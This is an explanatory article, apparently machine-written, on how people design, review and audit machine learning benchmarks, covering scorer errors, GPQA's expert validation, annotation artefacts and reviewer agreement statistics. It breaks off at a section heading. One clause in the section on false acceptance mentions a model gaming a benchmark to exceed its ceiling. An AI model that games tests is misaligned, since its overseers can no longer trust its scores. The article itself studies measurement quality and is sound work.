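# Human oversight and auditing in the construction of machine learning benchmarks

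## What is a benchmark made of, and where do people come in?

A machine learning benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the responses, that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. Developers run benchmarks while they build a model, to see whether a change has helped, and publish the scores when they release it. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, points out that people always help create the "ground truth", the answers that count as correct, even when the test itself runs without them.

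Benchmark scores also influence decisions outside research. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* states that benchmark results inform the company's deployment and safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, the policy by which it judges dangerous capabilities. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards institute NIST says it expects evaluation reports to inform what organisations buy and install. According to Eriksson and colleagues, the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks when regulators classify general-purpose models as posing systemic risk. A wrong answer key can therefore indirectly affect a decision to release or buy a model.

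The people who supply benchmark questions and labels have changed. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs from 2009, got its labels from paid online crowd workers. Later benchmarks borrowed from existing exams. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) gathered 7,787 science questions that examiners had written for schoolchildren. For *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), students collected 15,908 questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. As models got better at these questions, benchmark makers turned to specialists for harder ones, as in Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions from many academic fields) and FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems). They also built agent benchmarks, in which a model acts in a software environment and is scored on the result.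 Checking has become harder too, going from photo labels that almost anyone can verify to research mathematics that very few people can check, and only with hours of work.

### The parts of an item

An item is one question or task, with everything needed to pose and score it. It has an instruction, an answer key and a scorer, and in an agent benchmark it also has an environment.

A school science question from the 2018 collection shows the first three at their simplest. The instruction is "Which property of air does a barometer measure?", with four options (speed, pressure, humidity and temperature). The answer key is B, the letter of the second option, and the scorer compares the letter in the response with it. Somebody still has to decide what happens when a model writes "pressure" without a letter, or gives the letter and then a paragraph reconsidering it. A stricter rule fails some models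 for their formatting, while a looser one that searches the response for the word "pressure" would accept "it does not measure pressure" and any response that listed all four options. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes both problems with the looser rule in a checklist for benchmark builders.

People also decide which items to include. Clark and colleagues ran two crude programs on their questions. One searched a large body of web text for a sentence stating the answer, and the other measured which words tend to occur together. Only questions that both programs got wrong went into the harder "Challenge" portion. The barometer question was not among them because the web has many sentences about barometers and air pressure.

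An example of a coding item is `incr_list`, one of 164 short problems in HumanEval, the test set from Chen, Tworek and colleagues' *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). The instruction gives the first line of a Python function, a one-sentence description (return the list with 1 added to every element) and two worked examples, the first turning [1, 2, 3] into [2, 3, 4]. The answer key is a one-line reference solution, `return [i + 1 for i in l]`. The scorer uses unit tests, which run the model's function on several inputs and check the outputs, so the model's code doesn't have to match the reference solution. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem.

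Benchmark makers run code to score it because many different programs can do the same job. Chen and colleagues tried comparing the text of programs instead, using BLEU, a standard measure of overlap between two passages, and found that incorrect programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did. Prose answers can also be right in many different wordings, but nobody can run them, so benchmark makers use human graders or a model judge, which is a language model that scores answers in a person's place.

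In an agent benchmark, the environment is part of the question. A task in Jimenez, Yang and colleagues' *SWE-bench* (2023), for example, consists of a bug report or feature request, a snapshot of a real codebase, the fix that human programmers made, and tests that failed before that fix and passed after it. Other agent benchmarks give the model tools for booking flights or editing records, and score either the state its actions left or the results the tools returned. Both methods work only if each tool did what its description says, as *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) points out. In one released benchmark, the tools returned a message to the agent saying they had made a change when they had made none. The maintainers had deliberately left the change out and documented this, but the scorer counted the message as evidence that the change had happened.

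The parts also have to agree with one another, and a person who checks them one at a time can miss a mismatch. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two such cases from ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks. In one, the instruction told the model to analyse a heart recording sampled at 1,000 hertz, but the reference solution opened a different file, sampled at 100 hertz. In the other, the instruction asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for molecular structure, but the scoring script searched the list for the drug's ordinary name. Both items had passed several rounds of human review, and the benchmark's creators confirmed both defects. Tu and colleagues suspect that many errors of this kind occur because people who have solved a problem one way stop noticing the choices they made, and so leave them out of the instruction.

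### Who decides what

Six human roles recur in the making of benchmarks. Usage varies from project to project, and one person often fills several.

| Role | When | What the person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Author | During design | What to ask, which response counts as correct, and how to check it |
| Annotator | During construction | Which label an existing image, recording or text receives |
| Reviewer | Before release | Whether an item is clear, solvable and correctly keyed |
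| Adjudicator | After a disagreement or a flag | Who is right, and whether the item stays, changes or goes |
| Auditor | After the benchmark exists | Which items are wrong, in what way and how badly |
| Grader | After a model has responded | Whether this particular response earns the mark |

A grader's mistake affects the mark on only one response, unlike mistakes by the other people involved. An error by an item's author, for example, is repeated for every model tested on that item until someone rechecks it.

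Audits can also be wrong. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking, had one listener check 197 clips. Seven labellers had all disagreed with three of the listener's verdicts, and a second listen showed that the labellers were right. OpenAI combined auditing with adjudication when it checked a coding benchmark. It gave every flagged task to five software engineers and sent their disagreements on for further investigation.

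Models now share some of these jobs. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. New items were written by hand in 43.3% of them, and language models generated at least some items in 31.2%. For scoring, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, 17.1% on a model judge and 13.0% on human ratings. So in most of these benchmarks no person looked at the responses during scoring, and any human judgement in the score was made beforehand. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, recommends checking automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample.

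### False rejection, false acceptance and the score

A scorer can mark a correct response as wrong (a false rejection) or mark a wrong or incomplete response as correct (a false acceptance).

If the test suite for `incr_list` contained only the example [1, 2, 3], it would accept a function that always returned [2, 3, 4]. That example is extreme, but *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added many more test inputs to HumanEval and found a significant amount of wrong code that the original tests had accepted. A test could also reject correct solutions by requiring the function to raise an error on an empty list, which the instruction never mentions. The drug-list item had this kind of problem in practice, and a model that followed the instruction exactly failed.

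False acceptance can be common. τ-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, contains some requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. Zhu and colleagues found that a program that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o, then a leading model.

The effect of both errors on a score takes one line of algebra. Suppose that a share *f* of the items reject every response, a share *g* accept every response, and the rest work properly. Let *a* be the model's true success rate. The broken items contribute nothing in the first case and a full *g* in the second, and the model earns its true rate on what remains:

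$$\text{observed score} = (1 - f - g)\,a + g$$

If *f* = 0.20 and *g* = 0.05, a model with a true rate of 90% scores 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.05 = 72.5%, and one with a true rate of 60% scores 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.05 = 50%. The real gap of 30 points shrinks to 22.5. A model that doesn't game the benchmark can score at most 80%, and one with a true rate of 0% still scores 5%.

Per 100 items, the weaker model fails 50, including 20 that nobody could have passed. The stronger model fails only 27.5, including the same 20. As models improve, a growing share of their failures is therefore due to flaws in the benchmark rather than weaknesses in the models.

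Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, arrive at the same formula for model judges, where *f* is the chance that the judge rejects a correct response and *g* the chance that it accepts an incorrect one. The judge's errors raise true scores below *g*/(*f* + *g*) and lower those above it. In the example above, this threshold is 20%, so nearly every model worth testing gets a score that is too low. For a lenient judge that accepts 30% of incorrect responses and rejects 10% of correct ones, the threshold is 75%, and most models get a score that is too high.

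Anyone who knows *f* and *g* can estimate the true rate from the observed score by subtracting *g* and dividing by 1 − *f* − *g*. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. To estimate *f* and *g*, people have to mark a sample by hand. In one case that Lee and colleagues work through, about 200 human-marked examples are enough to narrow the true rate to an interval ten points wide. The division also magnifies any error in the estimates, and does so severely when *f* + *g* is close to 1.

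All of this assumes that the errors affect all models equally, in which case the formula compresses the gaps between models but cannot change their order. When error rates differ between models, equally good models can get different scores, and a worse model can outscore a better one. Suppose two models both truly succeed 80% of the time, but one tends to write code in a style that the tests often wrongly reject. If *g* is 0.05 for both, and *f* is 0.25 for that model and 0.10 for the other, they score 61% and 73% respectively. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes the corresponding point about model judges, that applying one correction to every model gives biased comparisons when the judge's error rates differ between models.

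How often the assumption fails probably depends on the benchmark. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) studied image benchmarks built from pictures that earlier models had got wrong. It suggests that bad labels may hurt strong models most, because a larger share of their failures can fall on pictures with no correct label. Even so, correcting the labels changed the models' rankings less than their accuracy.

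A wrong answer key rejects the right answer and accepts a particular wrong one, as the barometer item would if its key were "humidity". A model that scored above the ceiling on a benchmark with many such keys would be reproducing the annotators' mistakes. *TamilEOT* estimates that 97.1% of its labels are right, and warns that measured accuracy much above this would mean that a model was agreeing with labeller error. Its best model scored 86.13%, well below that level.

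### What a correct score can still fail to measure

Even when *f* and *g* are both zero, a score can mislead because of contamination, the presence of a benchmark's items or solutions in a model's training data. The model may then produce a correct response from memory, which the scorer correctly marks as correct. Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand because their models had trained on a large fraction of the public code on GitHub, where more than ten repositories already held solutions to problems from a single programming-contest site. Keeping the questions or the answers private reduces the risk but also prevents outsiders from checking them.

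The broader notion is construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists developed it for tests of things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Bean and colleagues break a benchmark down into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. Even if every item is flawless, the task may not measure the phenomenon. An exam that forbids calculators uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so a high score on it is weak evidence that a model can handle awkward ones. Formatting requirements can also affect scores. In the review, 21.1% of the benchmarks asked for structured output such as JSON, a data format for programs, and a model can fail to produce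 it even when its answer is right.

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) takes the objection furthest, applying it to benchmarks that claim to measure general abilities such as "language understanding". It compares them to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to show everything in the whole wide world. Like any museum's collection, a benchmark is finite and specific, but people use it to support claims that go well beyond what it contains. A benchmark's makers can narrow the claim or argue that their tasks represent the ability. Bean and colleagues found some evidence for construct validity in only 53.4% of the articles they reviewed.

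## What do experts contribute when a benchmark is designed?

A benchmark's designers have to choose what ability to measure, which tasks represent it and what counts as a correct response. They also have to anticipate the shortcuts a model might take and find out how hard the items are for people. Software can help with some of this, but a person has to think of what to check.

### Choosing the ability and the tasks

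Some abilities are hard to define. People disagree about what "harmlessness" means, for example, so two careful designers could build different tests of it and rank the same models differently. In their review of 445 benchmarks, Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the articles defined what they were measuring, and that 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Many abilities also have several parts. An agent's "capabilities", for instance, include recognising what the user wants and producing output in the right format. Readers can't tell from a single overall score which part a model lacks, so Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts separately.

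The items in a benchmark are a small sample of the ones its designers could have used. In 12.3% of the reviewed benchmarks, the designers took items only from datasets that happened to be available. In 17.1%, they drew at least some items at random from a defined set of possible tasks. In 55.2%, they deliberately picked at least some items to cover the ability being tested, for example by collecting news sources with opposing views to test whether a model could combine them. How well such a sample covers the ability depends on how well the designers know the field. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query to answer somebody's question. GDPval is a more recent attempt to use such tasks, based on professionals' actual work.

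Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Leaving these out matters most when a benchmark is small. On 100 items, a model with a true success rate of 80% will score below 76% or above 84% about a quarter of the time by chance.

The review's figures also depend on judgement. One expert was mainly responsible for coding each article. When the team had 46 articles reviewed twice, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The percentages are therefore approximate. They also cover only benchmarks from leading conferences, which excludes many that companies have released without peer review.

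Deciding what counts as correct takes knowledge of the subject. The word problems in GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics benchmark, are supposed to test reasoning, but a model can reason correctly and still make an arithmetic mistake. Bean and colleagues suggest letting the model answer with an expression, such as (12 − 5) × 3, which the scorer would evaluate. For *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about UK public health guidance, staff with data science or public health experience checked the questions. They judged how much context about the population, place and period each question needed, and when a plausible wrong option became as defensible as the answer marked correct. Both judgements were partly subjective, and the reviewers settled their early disagreements as a group.

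In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) examined a benchmark's whole life, including its upkeep. They drew up 46 criteria from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users. They then scored 24 benchmarks on each criterion with 0, 5, 10 or 15 points, where 10 meant that the benchmark partly met the criterion. The average was 10.8 for design, 10.1 for documentation, 9.6 for maintenance and 6.2 for implementation, which covers working code and access to the data. The developers of 17 benchmarks had supplied no easy-to-run script for reproducing their published results, and the developers of 14 had neither tested a model more than once nor reported any uncertainty.

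The maintenance criteria cover whether the developers check that the code still runs, whether users can report problems, and whether a named person is responsible. If a benchmark doesn't meet these criteria, someone who finds a wrong answer key after release may have nobody to report it to.

Reuel and colleagues gave every criterion equal weight in scoring benchmarks, so commenting the code counts as much as involving domain experts. They also did not assess whether a benchmark measures its intended ability, which they say would take in-depth analysis by experts in each field. Their lowest score, 5.5, went to MMLU, which consists of exam questions that students gathered online. GPQA, which consists of science questions written by experts, scored 11.0.

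### How experts and non-experts checked GPQA

David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, in 2023. It consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The main version has 448, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), a paper that uses it as test material. Each question went through five steps:

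1. An expert who held or was pursuing a PhD in the field wrote the question, the correct option and three wrong ones.
2. A second expert in the same field tried to answer it and commented on it.
3. The writer revised the question, once.
4. A third expert answered the revised version.
5. Three skilled people from other fields tried to answer it, with unrestricted use of the web.

The team paid nearly $100 an hour on average. A typical question took two hours in all: about 30 minutes to write, 15 minutes for each expert check and a budgeted 20 minutes for each non-expert. The whole dataset cost about $120,000, not counting Rein's salary. Validators could also earn large bonuses for answering correctly. A flat fee per question would have rewarded quick guessing, and the non-experts' low scores might then have reflected only a lack of effort. The non-experts spent more than 35 minutes per question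 on average.

On the full set of questions, before any filtering, the expert validators chose the keyed answer 65% of the time. The team then read the responses that disagreed with the key. In a quarter of them, the validator had described making a mistake of their own. Counting those as agreement gives

$$0.65 + 0.25 \times 0.35 \approx 0.74$$

Up to 26% of the unfiltered questions could have been faulty. The true share was probably lower, because specialists in the same field know different things and can answer a good question wrongly without realising why.

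When two experts independently choose the option marked correct, the question probably has one defensible answer, but it may still contain errors. One physics question in GPQA concerned Kraus operators, which describe how a process such as noise changes a quantum state. The question wrongly attributed the operators to the state itself, and it also contained a wrong coefficient. The first validator liked the question and remarked that a solver could find the answer by elimination. The second pointed out the bad wording, but only after the single round of revision had ended. A physicist who got in touch after the release could still tell which option was meant to be right.

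The non-experts scored 34%, against 25% for random guessing. Half an hour of searching helped these capable outsiders little, which is good evidence that the questions are hard for people outside the field. The low score is not evidence that the answer key is right, because a careful non-expert will also be marked wrong when the key is wrong. If a designer kept only the questions that non-experts failed and did nothing else, the share of wrong keys would tend to rise.

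Rein and colleagues used answers from both experts and non-experts to choose GPQA Diamond, the 198-question subset that most developers report. A question qualified if both experts answered it correctly, or if one did and the other had made a demonstrable mistake. It was excluded if more than one of the three non-experts answered it correctly.

Some doubtful questions still got through GPQA's expert validation. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a dataset of worked solutions with deliberate errors, a new group of experts reviewed GPQA Diamond and marked seven questions (3.5%) as unreliable because the experts disagreed with the original question writers. For several of these, one of the original validators had already expressed doubt about the answer, so giving more weight to the validators' comments might have caught some of the seven.

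People without subject expertise can't easily check a benchmark's answer keys. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looked for wrong keys statistically, using the pattern of which models miss which items. The researchers treated GPQA's keys as correct when measuring how well the method worked, because they couldn't reliably settle disputes about graduate science. Of the 165 GPQA questions analysed, the method still ranked six as suspicious. On these, weaker models answered almost at random while stronger ones converged on the same "wrong" option. Either a wrong key or a sound question with a tempting wrong answer would produce that pattern, and only someone who knows the subject can tell which.

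GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark came out. The best result in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a leaderboard last updated on 1 September 2026, is 95.45%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The model missed nine of the 198 questions, and experts had called seven of the 198 unreliable. The scores don't show whether those seven are among the nine it missed, but the benchmark has little left to measure. The next two models scored 95.20% and 94.70%, differences that could easily be luck on a test this short. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models. Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* uses GPQA as its main example of a recipe that no longer works, which is to write short text questions that are easy to grade and that human experts answer better than models do. The article recommends dropping one of those requirements, though each benchmark would then take more time and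 money.

### Shortcuts that item-by-item checking misses

GPQA's validators judged questions one at a time, but some faults exist only in the collection as a whole. The best-known example comes from natural language inference. In this task, a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair as entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it can't be true, or neutral if it might be.

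For SNLI, a large dataset from 2015, crowd workers took a photo caption as the premise and wrote one entailed, one neutral and one contradictory hypothesis. In one example, whose three labels are all correct, the caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks while talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis was that at least three people were on the dock. The neutral one was that she was selling the sticks to provide for her family, and the contradictory one was that she was not taking money for them.

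Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it had no way to do the task, but it labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

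The classifier had learned the crowd workers' habits, which researchers call annotation artefacts. To write a contradiction quickly, workers often added a word like "nobody" or "never". They also put cats into contradictions, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. For entailment they used vaguer words, such as "animal" or "outdoors", and for neutral hypotheses they often added a purpose. The designers' guidelines had probably encouraged this. In one example, two dogs running through a field became "animals outdoors", and the neutral hypothesis was about some puppies running to catch a stick.

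Models given both sentences seem to have relied on the same clues. The best of three leading models scored 86.5% on all of SNLI, but 72.7% on the items the hypothesis-only classifier misclassified. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that researchers had overestimated the field's progress.

Artefacts don't make any single item incorrect, so a reviewer reading the items one by one would have approved them. To find the problem, somebody had to think of hiding half of every item and testing what was left. Artefacts are also difficult to remove afterwards. If a designer deletes all contradictions that contain "no", the word becomes a clue that the answer is one of the other two labels. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such words across the labels, encouraging crowd workers to use more varied strategies, or flagging overused patterns while the workers are still writing.

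SNLI still contains clues that models can learn. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI again relied on "not", "nobody" and "never" to spot contradictions. Replacing the crowd workers with language models wouldn't solve the problem either, since *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports similar artefacts in hypotheses that models wrote.

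### How hard are the items for people?

A human baseline is the score people get on a benchmark's items under stated conditions. Without one, a reader can't tell whether a model's score of 60% is impressive. Bean and colleagues found that 32.4% of the articles they reviewed included a comparison with a human baseline.

A human baseline score depends heavily on who the participants are, how much time and help they have, and whether they have an incentive to try. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, therefore asks developers to report the number of participants, the conditions they worked under, and any differences between their test and the models'. It asks developers without a baseline to explain why and to offer another way to interpret the models' scores, such as the results of earlier models or expert judgement.

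Even a carefully measured baseline is misleading when it is reported for a different set of questions. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* describes GPQA Diamond as 198 questions on which PhD experts reach 65% and skilled non-experts 34%, but both figures come from GPQA before filtering. The 34% can't be right for Diamond, because at most one in three non-experts answered each Diamond question correctly, which caps their accuracy at 33.3%. The 65% is also misleading, because the team chose these questions partly for the experts' success on them. A model that scores 70% on Diamond therefore appears to beat the experts, although experts might well have scored higher than the model on the same questions. A fair baseline for Diamond would need new experts who played no part in choosing its questions.

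Designers can also start from what people find easy. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google collected elementary tasks that models sometimes fail, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote a first version of each task, called a seed. A seed had to test a single skill, and at least one of five models had to fail it at least once in four tries. (Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder benchmark, also excluded questions that current models could answer.) Finally, reviewers had to agree that the task was easy to explain, that people could solve it without special knowledge, and that a leading model's failure on it would look absurd.

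Kelly and colleagues then wrote several variants of each seed, changing names, clause order or picture layout while keeping the logic the same. This produced 315 "families" of five prompts, which they cut down in two rounds of checking.

In the first round, four people tried to solve each seed with pen and paper, without calculators, web search or AI. None of them had written or reviewed the task they were solving. They got 80.3% of the answers right, typically in about a minute and a half. The team dropped the families of the 64 seeds that at least two of the four people failed to solve. Reviewers had judged all the seeds easy for ordinary people, and they were wrong about a fifth of the time.

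The second round was an audit of the questions, variants, answer keys and grading, based partly on the models' responses. It removed 115 of the remaining 251 families. Some had ambiguous wording or pictures, or a wrong answer key, and in others a variant had changed the task. This is a surprisingly large cut, since the person who graded the human answers had blamed only 4 of the 248 wrong ones on the item. The difference is partly because people had attempted only the seeds, while the audit also covered the variants. People can also solve an ambiguous item by guessing what its author meant, without noticing that it has another reading.

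The final benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Three quarters of the prompts are variants, which nobody attempted for the human baseline. On one variant of a spatial task, 15 of the 18 tested models failed, though they rarely failed the other three prompts in its family. Kelly and colleagues had checked this family by hand and attribute the failures to a weakness that the models share. They may well be right, but a flaw in the prompt could produce the same pattern, and there are no human answers to that variant.

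People and models found different kinds of items hard. On the original 315 seeds, people did best on pictures (84%) and worst on mathematics and rule-following (76%). On the final seeds, models did best on mathematics and rule-following (98%) and worst on pictures (83%). A designer who wants items that are easy for people and hard for models therefore has to test them on both.

On the benchmark's main measure, a model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four tries, for a total of 16 correct responses. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try but passed 92.4% of families. This gap is almost the same among the 86 families whose seed all four people solved, so it isn't due to seeds that some people found hard.

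It is harder to say how people would compare with the models. Four people scored 90.8% on the 136 final seeds with one try each, and 12 of the 18 models scored higher on a single try at the whole benchmark. The human score is also somewhat inflated, because the team kept only seeds that at least three of these four people had solved. But the grader attributed all 50 remaining errors to slips by the people, who had no tools to check their work.

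Kelly and colleagues list as a limitation that people did not take the strict test. A rough calculation suggests how people might have done, assuming that the variants are as easy as the seeds and that each try is independent. If people's errors were spread evenly over all the families, they would pass about 21% of them (0.908^16). If they never erred on the 86 families whose seed everyone solved, and erred a quarter of the time on the other 50, they would pass about 64%. The best model's 92.4% is well above both estimates.

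## How many reviewers does an item need, and what does their disagreement mean?

Every project that puts more than one person on an item needs a rule for combining their verdicts. For Humanity's First Exam, four people tried each seed question, and the team dropped any seed that at least two of them failed. Dropping seeds after one failure, or only after four, would have produced a different benchmark.

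### Combining verdicts

Suppose that three reviewers check each item, that each catches a real flaw 60% of the time and wrongly flags a sound item 10% of the time, and that they err independently. If one flag is enough to mark an item as flawed, a flaw goes undetected only when all three miss it, so they catch 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% of flaws. But they also wrongly flag 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of sound items. If a majority has to flag an item, they catch 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 64.8% of flaws and wrongly flag 2.8% of sound items.

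| Rule | Flaws caught | Sound items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60% | 10% |
| Three reviewers, any flag counts | 93.6% | 27.1% |
| Three reviewers, majority vote | 64.8% | 2.8% |
| Five reviewers, any flag counts | 99.0% | 41.0% |
| Five reviewers, majority vote | 68.3% | 0.9% |

Majority vote suppresses false alarms well, but it is hardly better than a single reviewer at finding flaws and can even be worse. If each reviewer caught only 40% of flaws, which seems plausible for subtle ones, a majority of three would catch about 35%.

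The choice of rule depends on what happens to a flagged item. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are flawed. If one flag is enough, the three reviewers flag about 94 flawed items and 244 sound ones. Deleting everything they flag would leave only about 6 flawed items, but would also remove more than a quarter of the sound ones. A majority vote flags about 65 flawed items and 25 sound ones, leaving about 35 flawed items in the benchmark. With an adjudicator, a team can count any flag and still keep most of the sound items, but the adjudicator has to review about 338 items. This is often a sensible use of an expert's time, because judging a specific objection is usually easier than thinking of it. When OpenAI screened SWE-bench to make SWE-bench Verified, it took a cautious approach and counted the most severe of three reviewers' verdicts. It later assigned five engineers to each flagged task in SWE-Bench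 Pro.

### Shared blind spots

The 93.6% figure depends heavily on reviewers missing flaws independently of each other. Suppose that 30% of the flaws in a coding benchmark show up only when somebody runs the code, and all three reviewers only read it. Each catches six in seven of the other flaws, so each still has a catch rate of 60%. Together they now catch 69.8%. Adding more reviewers who only read the code could not raise that past 70%, so adding one who runs it would help more. Majority vote catches 66.1%, so counting every flag has lost nearly all of its advantage.

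Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this effect in a panel of nine language models from seven developers. The models labelled 1,000 items from MultiNLI, one of the premise-and-hypothesis datasets whose annotation artefacts Gururangan and colleagues had exposed. A formula from survey sampling, due to Leslie Kish, converts *k* correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

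$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

The average correlation between two judges' errors, $\bar{\phi}$, was 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more similar judges would keep the total below 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, while a majority of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02% of the items they all agreed on.

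Ambiguity in the items seems to explain at most a small part of the problem. Kohli drew the items from cases on which people had originally disagreed, but even on the 179 items where at least 80% of human annotators chose the same label, the nine models were worth only 2.67 votes.

People did better, with ten human labels carrying as much information as an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones across three datasets. But the comparison is biased toward people, because the "correct" label for each item was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. A mistake that most people share would count as the right answer.

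### When reviewers give ratings

Some benchmarks ask people to rate quality on a scale, and then the number of raters matters in a different way. *PainterBench* (2026), which tests how creatively models draw, bases its choice on the Spearman–Brown formula. If two people's ratings of the same drawing correlate at ρ, the average of *k* ratings has reliability

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

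In an earlier collection of 11,075 drawings, ρ was 0.39 for creativity, and five ratings per drawing would give a reliability of 0.75. The new benchmark's pilot covered only 30 drawings, which left its ρ uncertain, so the designers planned for the low end of the plausible range and chose twelve ratings per drawing.

The Spearman–Brown formula has the same denominator as Kish's, but in it a higher correlation between raters, ρ, means more reliable ratings, because agreement is taken as a sign that the raters see the same quality in the drawing. A prejudice shared by all the raters would also raise ρ, and nobody can distinguish the two without an outside standard of creativity.

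Too few raters can also make a ranking of models nearly meaningless. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated the emojis that language models had chosen for 290 sentences. Differences between annotators accounted for 22.1% of the variation in ratings, and differences between models for 0.7%. Leaving out one annotator moved Claude 3 Haiku from third place to first, and leaving out another moved it to last. Reaching the usual standard of reliability would require 27 annotators. Adding more sentences while keeping only three annotators would never be enough, because the ratings would still depend on those three people's quirks.

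The number of raters an item needs can rise further when researchers account for each rater's habits across items. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), doing so raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another.

### What Cohen's kappa measures

Two reviewers who pass almost everything will agree most of the time even if they never notice the same flaw. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this by comparing observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce. Suppose that two reviewers check 100 items:

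| | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A passes | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 items, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each flags 30% of items. If they did so at random, both would flag 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of items and both would pass 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, for a chance agreement of 0.58. Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the reviewers achieved:

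$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.52$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

The correction for chance agreement is large when flaws are rare. For *BenchBench* (2026), two raters looked for fatal flaws in a sample of model-written questions. They agreed on 97.3% of the 146 questions that both fully rated, but Krippendorff's alpha, a close relative of kappa, was only 0.32. At least one rater found a fatal flaw in five of the questions, and the published figures imply that both did in only one.

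Kappa doesn't measure whether the verdict reviewers agree on is right. It would still be 0.52 even if all 20 items that both reviewers flagged were sound. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the example of two witnesses to an event, who "may well share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong".

A higher kappa can accompany a worse review. On a benchmark with 10% flawed items, two of the independent reviewers from the earlier example would have an expected kappa of about 0.18, yet three such reviewers would together catch 93.6% of flaws. If the reviewers shared the blind spot for flaws that appear only when the code runs, kappa would rise to about 0.30, but the three would catch only 69.8% of flaws. Kappa also depends on the share of items that are flawed. If half were flawed, the same independent reviewers would have a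 kappa of about 0.27 with no change in their skill. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, conclude that standard agreement measures are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a high-quality set of labels.

Many researchers still treat an agreement score of 0.8 as a pass mark. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, showed that this is unsafe for data used in machine learning. Models can tolerate a lot of disagreement if it looks like random noise, but if it follows a pattern, a model can learn that pattern along with the real signal, and its measured performance then overstates its real performance.

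### Estimating the truth and the reviewers together

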